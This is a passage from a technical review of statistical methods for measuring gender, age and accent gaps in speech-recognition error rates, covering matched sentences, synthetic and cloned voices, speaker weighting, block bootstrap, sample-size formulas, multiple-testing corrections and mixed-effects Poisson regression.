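Matching removes differences between the sentences but not between the people who read them. Herron and colleagues point out that recordings by one speaker are not independent, and a paired t-test on sentences ignores this. If one man read 40 of the 131 matched sentences and his poor microphone added 5 points to his error rate, the average gap would shift by 1.5 points. With the standard error of 0.8 from the example above, a shift of that size is on the edge of significance. An analyst who knows who read each sentence can check for this by leaving out one reader at a time. In Fleurs, the analyst would first have to guess from the voices which recordings share a reader.

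Recording conditions differ too. Conneau and colleagues kept recordings from both quiet and noisy places, without processing them. If the men were recorded in noisier rooms, every matched pair would include that difference, and collecting more pairs would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Sentences that share a number can differ in difficulty between languages. A name that is common in English-language text may be rare in Khmer, and a translation may be longer or more awkward than the original. The baseline recogniser that Conneau and colleagues trained had an average CER of 10.7% in Western European languages, 15.6% in sub-Saharan African ones and 24.6% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, although the sentences had the same content. The amount of training speech and the writing system both contribute to these differences. For example, the recogniser often wrote Urdu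 words in the script used for Hindi, a language that sounds very similar, and each character in the wrong script counted as an error.

Matching sentences is most useful for comparisons within a language. It can show whether women and men get different error rates on the same Finnish sentences, and the test can be repeated in Greek with translated sentences. But if the gap is 1 percentage point in Finnish and 3 in Greek, the Greek recogniser is not necessarily less fair, because 3 points may be a smaller share of a higher error rate.

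### One passage for everyone

Finding matched sentences after recording wastes much of the data. Collectors can avoid this by having everyone read the same text. In the Speech Accent Archive, people from around the world read a 69-word English paragraph that begins "Please call Stella". McGuire's 28 speakers all read the same 100 sentences, and the Brazilian volunteers in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues read the same page of Dostoevsky.

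If everyone reads the same passage, the analyst can calculate one error rate per person and compare the groups directly. The comparison can include every speaker, even if there are many more women than men. The text's difficulty raises or lowers all the rates together, so it does not need to be measured.

A gap measured on one passage may depend on the words in it. In a 69-word text, one error changes a person's WER by 1.4 percentage points, and a single name that the recogniser gets wrong in one accent can create much of a gap. Adding readers makes the estimate for that passage more precise but does not show whether the gap would be the same with other words. A well-known passage may also have been in the training data, so the recogniser can fill in words it did not recognise from the sound. Having every speaker read the same several passages would reduce the first problem, and using newly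 written text would avoid the second.

Speakers who read the same text still have to be comparable. Tatman and Kasten used recordings of people reading the passage "Comma Gets a Cure". According to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, voice professionals supplied all the speech in the General American group. People who speak for a living probably articulate more clearly and use better microphones, so part of that group's advantage over the regional dialects may have come from training and equipment.

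### Generating the same words in different voices

Speech synthesis seems to solve all these problems. The software can read any text in any voice without background noise, and the researcher can change the apparent gender while keeping everything else the same.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, held the sentence constant in a test set called TRIAD. They wrote 120 sentences and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash speech synthesiser read each one in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful, angry or whispered. This produced 28,800 recordings. The voices combine two genders, three age bands and four accents: American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin. Listeners who heard a sample mostly agreed with the intended gender, age and accent.

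Two speech assistants then answered a comprehension question about each sentence. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 was correct 93.8% of the time for American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. The gaps between age bands were 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's. Because the words were the same, something in the synthetic audio must have caused the differences.

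A synthetic accent may differ from the accent as real people speak it. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that all the voices come from one synthesiser, which may render some accents less clearly than others. They argue that the gap cannot come only from testing a Google model on Google's voices, because OpenAI's model shows it too. But both models were tested on the same audio, and an unclear Mandarin accent would have made both less accurate. Their comparison with real speech is stronger support, because the differences between groups on TRIAD had a correlation of 0.86 with those on real recordings.

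TRIAD is poorly suited to measuring gaps in transcription errors because its makers ran every recording through a recogniser and regenerated any in which more than 5% of the words came out wrong. One error was enough in a sentence of fewer than 20 words. This check removed the recordings that would show a recogniser failing on a voice. Only 3.1% of the recordings needed replacing, which suggests that the synthetic accents were easy to recognise in the first place.

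An earlier test also showed little difference between groups. *Audiobox* (2023) describes a speech generator that read the same texts in women's and men's voices with many accents. A recogniser's WER was about 1.5% for every group, and the generator's makers concluded that it worked equally well for all of them. But real accents produce gaps of many percentage points, so the generator may have left out much of what makes them hard to recognise.

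Another option is to copy real people's voices. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a study of spoken multiple-choice questions, recorded one American, one British and one Indian speaker, then used software to read 400 questions in a copy of each voice. The results closely matched those from ready-made synthetic voices. With only one speaker per accent, though, the test cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual voice.

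Voice conversion changes the voice in a real recording while keeping the words. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Sarı and colleagues used it to alter a speaker's apparent gender, age and education, then trained a recogniser to give the same output for the original and converted recordings. Lin and colleagues warn that conversion also alters rhythm and speaking rate, so the two recordings differ in more than the intended trait. Ordinary conversion leaves the accent unchanged.

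Voice conversion can itself add recognition errors. In *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora* (2025), a Japanese study, conversion raised the recogniser's CER, especially for female speakers. A researcher who compared men's original recordings with versions converted to women's voices could mistake this damage for a gender gap. Converting every recording, including men's voices to other men's, would cause some damage to both groups, but the comparison would still be unfair if the conversion software handles women's voices less well.

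### How synthetic speech differs from real speech

Tuncer and colleagues measured what synthetic voices lack by rebuilding 507 Turkish Common Voice recordings step by step. They began with a ready-made voice, then used one with a pitch close to the speaker's, then a clone of the speaker. They also added the background noise and sound quality of the original recording. Six recognisers transcribed each version.

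The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true WER as well as each synthetic set does. The figures are for the XTTS synthesiser.

| Version | Correlation with real recordings, by sentence | WER, synthetic minus real (points) | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made voice | 0.38 | −5.7 | 9 |
| Voice with similar pitch | 0.38 | −7.9 | 5 |
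| Ready-made voice, original sound quality | 0.35 | −1.8 | 45 |
| Clone of the speaker | 0.44 | +0.5 | 32 |
| Clone, original sound quality | 0.44 | +5.2 | 19 |

The 507 sentences in a ready-made voice gave about as much information as nine real recordings. Matching the speaker's pitch did not help, which is a reason for caution in studies that treat pitch as the main difference between women's and men's voices. Cloning helped more with some synthesisers than others. The best combination, a clone from the program Chatterbox with the original sound quality added, gave as much information as 122 real recordings (95% interval 49 to 239).

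Cloned voices can match real ones on which sentences are hard to recognise without matching their overall error rate. Clones made by the synthesiser VoxCPM2 best matched the real recordings on sentence difficulty, with a correlation of 0.62. But their speech was so clear that the word error rate (WER) was 10.2 points too low, and the set was only as useful as three recordings.

Synthetic speech can also cause errors that a human voice would not. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examined sentences that five older recognisers got wrong in a synthetic voice. Between 13% and 34% of these failures, depending on the recogniser, were false alarms, meaning that the recogniser correctly transcribed a human reading of the same sentence. Many of the false alarms came from unclear synthetic audio.

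The distortion affects an absolute gap only if it is unequal for the two groups. Results for children show that it can be very unequal, and that its direction depends on the synthesiser. In *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results for Child Speech* (2022), a recogniser trained on adults had a WER of 3.4% on real adults, 15.3% on real children and 25.6% on synthetic children. Replacing the real children's speech with synthetic speech would have widened the age gap from 12 to 22 points.

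Newer synthesisers err in the other direction, producing speech that is easier to recognise than real speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one model had a WER of 2.1% on synthetic children's voices and 16.4% on real ones. Training that model on synthetic speech exaggerated the difference, but a model trained only on real children's speech also did better on the synthetic voices, with a WER of 4.4% against 8.8%. Tuncer and colleagues cite a similar result from Tay and colleagues, who found almost six times as many errors on real child speech as on synthetic child speech.

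Cloning real speakers brings back the problem of uneven recording quality, which synthesis was meant to solve. Tuncer and colleagues note that a clone takes on part of the sound quality of the recording it copies. If the men were recorded on worse microphones than the women, the men's clones would sound worse too, even when reading identical text. To avoid this, researchers could clone people who all recorded in the same room with the same microphone, as Kjartansson's volunteers did. They could then check the resulting gap against real recordings of the same people.

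## How many speakers does a comparison need, and how should they be weighted?

Even when everyone reads the same sentences, a group's error rate is measured only on the speakers who took part. How well it represents other women or men depends on the number of speakers and each one's weight in the average.

### Pooling words or averaging speakers

Suppose a group has two speakers. One recorded 1,000 words, of which the recogniser gets 5% wrong, and the other recorded 100 words, of which it gets 30% wrong. Pooling all the words gives 80 errors in 1,100 words, a WER of 7.3%. Averaging the two speakers' error rates gives 17.5%.

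The pooled rate is the share of all words that the recogniser transcribed incorrectly. A company that pays someone to correct its transcripts needs this figure, provided its customers talk in the same proportions as the test speakers. The average by speaker is the mean of the individual speakers' error rates, so each person counts equally. People usually have this average in mind when they ask whether a recogniser works equally well for women and men.

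The weakness of pooling is that a few talkative people can dominate. If speakers differ much more from each other than their individual rates vary by chance, the pooled rate is only as reliable as an equally weighted average of this many people:

effective number of speakers = (total words)² / (sum of the squares of each speaker's words)

In the example, this is 1,100² / (1,000² + 100²), or 1.2 speakers instead of two.

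Averaging by speaker has the opposite weakness. Someone who recorded ten words counts as much as someone who recorded a thousand, although a single error changes the first person's rate by ten points. To get the most precise average, an analyst would weight each speaker by

1 / (variance between speakers + chance variance of that speaker's measured rate)

If true WER averages about 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between speakers, and errors occur independently, a speaker with 1,000 words should get 1.3 times the weight of one with 100 words and 4.4 times the weight of one with ten. Pooling all the words would give that speaker 10 and 100 times the weight instead. Equal weights are therefore close to ideal unless some speakers recorded very little, and requiring a minimum number of words per speaker avoids most of those cases.

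Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker, but their formula first averages the WERs of each person's recordings. This lets one short recording distort a speaker's rate. If a recogniser transcribes nine ten-word recordings perfectly and makes four errors on a one-word recording, the formula gives that speaker a WER of 40%. Dividing the four errors by all 91 words gives 4.4%. It seems better to calculate one WER from all of a speaker's words, then average those rates across speakers.

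### Why more recordings cannot replace more people

When everyone records the same amount, the choice of average matters much less, but the number of people still limits precision. If *n* speakers make *k* recordings each, the variance of the group's average is

(variance between speakers) / *n* + (variance between one speaker's recordings) / (*n* × *k*)

More recordings per person shrink only the second term. The figures in the table are based on assumed standard deviations of 5 points between speakers and 20 points between recordings by the same speaker.

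| Speakers | Recordings each | Total recordings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Ten times as many recordings by the same ten people barely help. Spreading the original 1,000 recordings over 100 people halves the standard error.

The same formula shows how many independent recordings a dataset is worth:

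effective number of recordings = total recordings / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between recordings by the same speaker, which equals the between-speaker share of the total variance. With the figures above, *ρ* is 25/425, or about 0.06. The Sonos voice-control data contains 170,000 recordings but only 1,038 speakers, according to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026). At a correlation of 0.06, those recordings would give the same precision as about 16,000 independent ones.

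Taking one recording from each person avoids the problem. *VIBE* (2026), a study of bias in language models that accept audio, did this for accents, with 406 second-language speakers who each read the same English paragraph. For gender, it used 7,442 clips from only 91 actors.

### How many speakers are enough?

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group, based on the gap *δ* that the study should be able to detect, the standard deviation *σ* between speakers, and the acceptable risk of error.

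With *n* speakers in each group, each average has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The difference between two independent averages has a variance of 2*σ*²/*n*, so its standard error is *σ*√(2/*n*). A test reports a gap as significant when the measured difference exceeds a set number of standard errors, *z*<sub>α</sub>. A true gap exactly that large would pass only half the time, because chance makes the measured difference too small as often as too large. To pass more often, the true gap must exceed the threshold by a further margin, *z*<sub>β</sub>:

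*δ* / (*σ*√(2/*n*)) > *z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>

Solving for *n* gives

*n* > 2 × (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 35 speakers per group, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They describe the test as one-sided, but 35 is the answer for a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² = 35.3). A one-sided test would lower 1.96 to 1.64 and the answer to about 28. The two-sided figure is the right one to use because nobody knows in advance whether women or men will have more errors.

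A gap of 10 points is very large for gender. With a gap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula gives about 390 speakers per group. This number is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers.

Few languages have that many. The table gives speaker counts from Attanasio and colleagues for the parts of each dataset they tested. The last column shows the smallest gap a study would have an 80% chance of detecting if error rates had a standard deviation of 5 points between speakers and each speaker counted equally.

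| Dataset and language | Men | Women | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, English | 2,262 | 476 | 0.7 |
| Common Voice, French | 876 | 213 | 1.1 |
| Common Voice, Finnish | 52 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Common Voice, Serbian | 39 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Common Voice, Yoruba | 14 | 20 | 4.9 |
| VoxPopuli, Slovak | 26 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Fleurs, Yoruba | 7 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Fleurs, French | 4 | 6 | 9.0 |

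Attanasio and colleagues measured average gender gaps of about one point or less, so a real gap of that size would usually go undetected in most of these languages. The Fleurs figures are also too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is known, and four speakers give a poor estimate of it.

Uneven contributions make an error rate even less reliable. Attanasio and colleagues report a Gini index for each group, which is 0 when everyone made the same number of recordings and approaches 1 when one person made nearly all of them. For the 20 Yoruba women in Common Voice, it is 0.64. The index would have this value if, for example, four of the women had each made 21% of the recordings and the other 16 had each made 1%. A pooled error rate would then be about as reliable as one from six women who contributed equally.

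### Resampling whole speakers

A bootstrap that redraws individual recordings treats recordings by one person as independent, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, redraw blocks of related recordings instead. They developed the method to compare two recognisers, but it also works for a gender gap, with each speaker as a block:

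1. Put all of each speaker's recordings in one block.
2. From the women's blocks, draw as many as there are women, with replacement, so that some women appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the men.
3. Calculate the gap between the two groups.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Liu and Peng tested the method on simulated data, in which one recogniser had a true WER of 10.0% and the other 9.5%. Each test set had 3,000 recordings of 100 words, in blocks of five or 30. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true difference.

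| Recordings per block | Correlation within blocks | Redrawing recordings | Redrawing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 76.9% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the ordinary intervals much too narrow when each block has 30 recordings. In the last row, the correct intervals were 3.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones, as the formula for the effective number of recordings predicts.

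On real recordings of meetings, resampling blocks made the confidence interval about twice as wide. The increase may well be larger for a gender gap. When two recognisers transcribe the same people, a speaker who is hard to understand raises both error rates, so much of that speaker's effect cancels out in the difference. This doesn't happen when comparing women with men, because each speaker belongs to only one group.

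Redrawing blocks requires knowing which recordings belong together. When the groupings are unknown, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates them from the data. *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* proposes mixed-effects regression as another way to allow for differences between speakers. It first shows that redrawing recordings gives significant gender gaps in opposite directions on LibriSpeech's two test sets.

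The block bootstrap is also unreliable with few speakers. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of reinforcement learning experiments, advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than ten independent units because they give too many false alarms. With four women and four men whose error rates follow a bell curve, a block bootstrap interval would wrongly exclude zero about 14% of the time instead of 5%. A t-test on the speakers' averages is safer because it accounts for the small sample, but it can detect only very large gaps.

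### The significance test in the 19-language study

Attanasio and colleagues used resampling to decide which of their gender gaps were statistically significant. For each language, they drew 40% of the recordings from the gender with fewer recordings and the same number from the other gender. They stratified the samples by speaker and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They then averaged the 1,000 error rates for each gender and compared the two averages with a t-test.

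A sample with equal numbers of recordings from women and men can still give some speakers more weight than others. Stratified sampling normally preserves each speaker's share of their group's recordings, so someone who made a third of the women's recordings would also account for about a third of the women's recordings in each sample.

Stratifying also requires speaker identities, which Fleurs does not provide. Attanasio and colleagues therefore used a speaker-verification model, which produces similar lists of numbers for recordings of the same voice. They grouped similar lists within each gender and treated each group as one person. For English, this gave 13 men and either 15 or 16 women (the paper reports both figures).

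This is a sensible solution, but the grouping may split one person who recorded in two rooms, or merge two people with similar voices and the same microphone. Splitting makes the data appear to have more independent speakers than it does. Researchers could estimate how often these mistakes happen by running the same software on Common Voice, which identifies its speakers, and comparing the groups with the real identities.

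The t-test has a more serious problem. It treats the 1,000 error rates as independent measurements, although they all come from the same recordings of the same people. Its result is

t = (women's average − men's average) / √((variance of women's rates + variance of men's rates) / number of draws)

The analyst chooses the number of draws, and increasing it can make a difference statistically significant without any new recordings. If the averages differ by 0.2 points and the error rates in each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 draws give a t of 1.0, which is far from significant. With 1,000 draws, t is 4.5 and the p-value is below 0.00001.

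The test would therefore show gaps where none exist. Suppose a recogniser has the same average error rate for men and women, with a standard deviation of 5 points between speakers. In a sample of 14 men and 20 women, the measured averages will typically differ by one or two points because of who happened to take part. If the 1,000 error rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each group, any difference above 0.13 points is significant in the t-test, which would happen in about 94% of such datasets.

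Researchers in other fields have warned about similar tests. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) found that a t-test on repeated random splits of one dataset had such a high rate of false alarms that he advised never using it. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues point out that researchers can control the p-value by choosing how many simulations to run.

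The flaw affects the 19-language study's claims of significance, but not the measured gaps. The main finding, that the direction of the gap varies between datasets and languages, still stands, though the p-values may understate how much of that variation is due to chance. Attanasio and colleagues have published their transcripts and the guessed speaker identities for Fleurs, so others could repeat the analysis by resampling whole speakers.

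In a valid bootstrap, extra draws only make the ends of the interval more stable. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends 10,000 draws for routine use, so that random variation in the resampling doesn't determine the conclusion.

### Outlying speakers

Herron and colleagues remove outliers that are more than three standard deviations from the mean, but this rule cannot work within a small group. An extreme value inflates the standard deviation, so no member of a group of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the group's mean. For ten people, that maximum is 2.85, so the rule would never exclude anyone.

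Publishing every speaker's error rate is more informative. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports these rates for a test with five speakers. Their WERs range from 90.6% to 102.3%, so the pooled rate of 97.8% is not due to one unusual speaker. Averaging by speaker gives almost the same result, 98.0%. The paper does not try to explain the differences between the five, because it includes no information about the speakers and no check of which material each one recorded.

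### Groups defined by several traits

Studying traits in combination takes many more speakers. If a study tests whether the gender gap differs between two accents, the difference between the two gaps has twice the variance of either one. With a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 71 people in each of four groups, or more than 280 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference between women and men takes only about 70 in total.

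One response is to merge groups. Herron and colleagues suggest combining the middle-aged bands, since voices change little in those years, and putting rare first languages into an "other" category. Merging the age bands probably loses little information. An "other" category is harder to interpret because its languages may share only their rarity in the dataset, and a good result for one can hide a bad result for another.

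Some datasets leave out small groups. Veliche and colleagues dropped the 66-and-over age band from Fair-Speech because it had too few speakers. This avoids an unreliable figure but also removes the adults whose voices are most likely to have aged.

Herron and colleagues look for the worst-served demographic combination in Fair-Speech by ranking combinations and keeping only those with enough speakers according to their formula. The formula requires fewer speakers for larger gaps, so if the analyst enters the measured gap, a more extreme result needs fewer speakers to be kept. With a measured gap of 40 points and a standard deviation of 15, three speakers would be enough. For Whisper, the combination with the highest error rate was a group of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had much lower error rates than Black speakers. Herron and colleagues warn that this kind of search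 can produce false conclusions. Choosing the smallest gap that matters before looking at the results, and entering that in the formula, would set the same minimum number of speakers for every group.

### Testing many languages and models

Attanasio and colleagues made 98 comparisons between women and men, one for each combination of model, dataset and language. Even with a valid test and no real gaps, about five would be significant at the 5% level.

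The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold to 0.0005. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real gap would then take 2.4 times as many speakers, or about 84 per group instead of 35.

Lin and colleagues point to the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for comparisons of many groups. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

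limit = 0.05 × rank / number of tests

then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Suppose tests in ten languages give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.041, and five above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so four languages pass. Only one would pass the Bonferroni correction, and five would count as significant with no correction.

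Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix p-values that were calculated wrongly. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender gaps in software that detects fake speech, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 288 tests, but it defines the p-value as the share of resamples in which the gap is exactly zero. A gap calculated from many recordings is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every p-value will be tiny, whether or not there is a real gap.

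Of the 34 gender tests in *AHELM* on matched Fleurs sentences and LibriSpeech, only one remains significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed an advantage for men on LibriSpeech. But each LibriSpeech reader supplied about 27 recordings on average. If recordings by the same reader have a correlation of just 0.06, the t-statistic shrinks from −3.22 to about −2.0, and none of the 34 results remains significant after correction.

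## How can regression separate gender, age, accent and wording?

Matching the 593 Fair-Speech speakers on every recorded trait splits them into 336 combinations. Regression instead estimates effects for each trait and assumes that they are the same for everyone, for example that the gender gap is equally large in every ethnic group. The same traits then require only 13 effects, because each trait needs one fewer than it has groups. People without a match can stay in the analysis.

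Zhe Liu, Irina-Elena Veliche and Fuchun Peng of Facebook proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression for recognition errors in *Model based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2022). The regression has five parts.

### Building the model

The regression models the number of errors in each recording with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count from the expected number, λ. For a ten-word recording with a 5% error rate, λ is 0.5, so the distribution predicts no errors in 61% of such recordings, one error in 30% and two or more in 9%. The distribution sets no upper limit on the number of errors, which suits the error rate because it can exceed 100%.

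**Word count.** Longer recordings contain more errors, so the model includes the length of the reference:

log(λ) = log(words) + μ

This is the same as λ = words × e^μ, so e^μ is the word error rate. Statisticians call log(words) an offset because the model estimates no coefficient for it. Using this offset assumes that twice as many words bring twice as many errors. Very short recordings don't follow this pattern, so an analyst may want to add length as a separate factor.

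**Group effect.** Women and men each get their own μ. If β is men's μ minus women's, then

men's WER / women's WER = e^β

A β of 0 means equal error rates, and a β of 0.33 means men's rate is 1.39 times women's. Veliche and colleagues found that ratio for Meta's video model on Fair-Speech, with a 95% interval of 1.26 to 1.53.

**Covariates.** Other factors enter as additional terms:

log(λ) = log(words) + μ + θ*x*

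Here *x* could be 1 for a noisy recording and 0 for a quiet one. If θ is 0.1, noise raises the expected number of errors by about 11%, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.11. β now measures the gap between women and men at the same noise level.

**Speaker effect.** Finally, each person gets a personal term *r*, shared by all of that person's recordings:

log(λ) = log(words) + μ + θ*x* + *r*

The model treats *r* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.4, about two thirds of speakers have error rates between 0.67 and 1.49 times the typical rate for their group. The model estimates σ and uses it to work out how uncertain β is. If it instead estimated a free coefficient for every speaker, those coefficients could absorb the whole gender gap.

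The speaker effect also means that e^β compares a typical man with a typical woman. A group's average error rate is higher than its typical rate by a factor of e^(σ²/2). The factor cancels out if σ is the same for both groups, as the model assumes. But if σ were 0.8 for men and 0.3 for women, men's average would be 32% higher than women's even if typical men and women had equal rates.

### False alarms in simulated data

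Liu, Veliche and Peng tested the model on simulated data in which two groups had no real gap. Each group had 5,000 ten-word recordings with a baseline error rate of 5%. A confound raised the expected number of errors by 11% in some recordings. The plain method divided one group's pooled WER by the other's and used a bootstrap interval to decide whether the ratio differed from 1. The regression included the confound as a variable. The table shows the results of 1,000 repetitions.

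| Recordings with the confound (group A / group B) | Plain method, average ratio | Plain method, false alarms | Regression, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% / 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% / 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

Even in the last row, the false gap is only 8% of the error rate, or less than half a percentage point. The plain method reports it so often because 5,000 recordings make the interval narrow. More recordings would make the problem worse by narrowing the interval further around the wrong value.

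Another simulation had no confound, but speakers differed from one another. Each group again had 5,000 recordings, divided equally among 100 or 500 speakers.

| Speakers per group | σ | Plain method, false alarms | Regression, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

Here the plain method's ratios were correct on average, but its false-alarm rate of 43% means that its intervals were about 40% as wide as they should have been.

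The simulations favour the regression because the simulated data came from the same equations that the regression fits. They show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are less certain to hold for real speech.

### The two LibriSpeech test sets

LibriSpeech has an easier test set, Test-Clean, with 20 men and 20 women, and a harder one, Test-Other, with 16 men and 17 women. Liu, Veliche and Peng trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training audio and calculated the ratio of its errors on men's speech to its errors on women's. A ratio below 1 means the recogniser made fewer errors on men's speech.

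| Method | Test-Clean, ratio (95% interval) | Test-Other, ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) |
| Regression with speaker effect | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |
| Regression with speaker effect and wording | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |

With the plain method, men did significantly better on one set and significantly worse on the other. Adding the speaker effect hardly changed the ratios, but it made both intervals much wider, so neither gap remained significant. The regression's two ratios differ by about 1.8 standard errors, so even the change of direction could be due to chance.

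On Test-Other, the interval in the second row still runs from 7% fewer errors for men to 76% more. The researchers also tested nearly 18,000 recordings of voice commands from 95 people. For these, the regression gave a ratio of 1.15 with an interval of 0.78 to 1.72. That interval is wider than the one for Test-Clean, even though there were almost seven times as many recordings.

### Wording as a covariate

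The last row of the table adds sentence embeddings. Liu, Veliche and Peng represented each word with 300 numbers from fastText, a program that gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways, and averaged them over each sentence. The regression estimated how each of the 300 averages was related to errors. The three researchers attribute any gap that remains after this adjustment to how people sound rather than what they say.

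On Test-Clean, the gap disappeared. On Test-Other, men's excess fell from 28% to 19%, and the researchers suggest that acoustic differences contribute to the remaining gap. But averaging discards word order and captures little about whether a particular name is hard to recognise, so the 19% may still include some effects of wording.

The adjustment can also remove too much. LibriSpeech's readers recorded different parts of books, so features of the text partly identify the reader. With 300 numbers per sentence and only 40 readers, the regression may attribute some errors to wording when they came from a reader's voice or microphone.

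A more direct method is possible when several people say the same words. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) gave each target word its own random effect and let the effects of gender and age vary from word to word. A few words that are hard only in men's recordings are then less likely to look like a general gender gap. A random effect for each sentence would work similarly in Fleurs, keeping the benefit of matched sentences without discarding those that only women or only men recorded.

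### The 2026 version for audio-language models

*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, August 2026) extends the method to language models that accept audio input. It still models insertions with a Poisson distribution. Deletions and substitutions cannot outnumber the words in the reference, so it models them with a binomial distribution, which treats each word as a separate chance of error. Both parts of the model share the same speaker effect.

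The embeddings now come from the model under test. One version averages the model's internal numbers from its first, middle and last layers as it processes the reference text. The other prompts the model to sum up the sentence in one word and uses its scores for every possible next word. Liu then compresses the output of either version to eight numbers. This assumes that the tested model's own representation is the best guide to which sentences are hard for it.

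Liu tested this in a simulation with spoken questions. Men's voices asked 800 simple questions and 200 hard ones, and women's voices asked 200 simple and 800 hard. Liu assigned scores to the answers at random, averaging 6 for simple questions and 5 for hard ones regardless of gender. Men's scores were 12% higher under the plain method, but the difference was 0.3% or less with embeddings. The test was easy because the embeddings clearly separated the simple questions, which were short and general, from the hard ones, which were long and technical.

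The model tested on LibriSpeech was Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. The table again shows men's errors relative to women's, and its last row uses the layer-averaging version of the embeddings.

| Method | Test-Clean, ratio (95% interval) | Test-Other, ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 0.72 (0.55–0.94) | 1.16 (1.01–1.33) |
| Regression without speaker effect | 0.72 (0.66–0.79) | 1.16 (1.09–1.24) |
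| Regression with speaker effect | 0.78 (0.60–1.01) | 1.13 (0.88–1.45) |
| Regression with speaker effect and wording | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

Liu concludes that individual speakers and differences between sentences largely explain the gaps. That is plausible for Test-Other, where the ratio falls almost to 1. On Test-Clean, men still have about 20% fewer errors in the final estimate, and the result lost significance mainly because the interval widened.

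The directions match those from 2022 even though the recognisers are very different, which suggests that the readers or their recordings cause the pattern. Whisper may be an exception, since ElGhazaly and colleagues found fewer errors for men on a LibriSpeech test with the same numbers of women and men as Test-Other.

### Turning the regression into a leaderboard score

ASR-FairBench, the leaderboard by Rai and colleagues, uses mixed-effects Poisson regression to rank recognisers on a tenth of Fair-Speech. It calculates the score as follows:

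1. For each trait, such as gender or ethnicity, the regression predicts a WER for every group.
2. The group with the lowest WER gets 100 points and the one with the highest gets 0. The others fall in between, in proportion to their WER.
3. A weighted average of the groups' points gives a score for the trait.
4. A test compares the regression with and without the trait. If the p-value is below 0.05, the score is multiplied by p / 0.05.
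5. The overall fairness score is the average across traits, and the final score is 10 × log₁₀(overall fairness score / WER).

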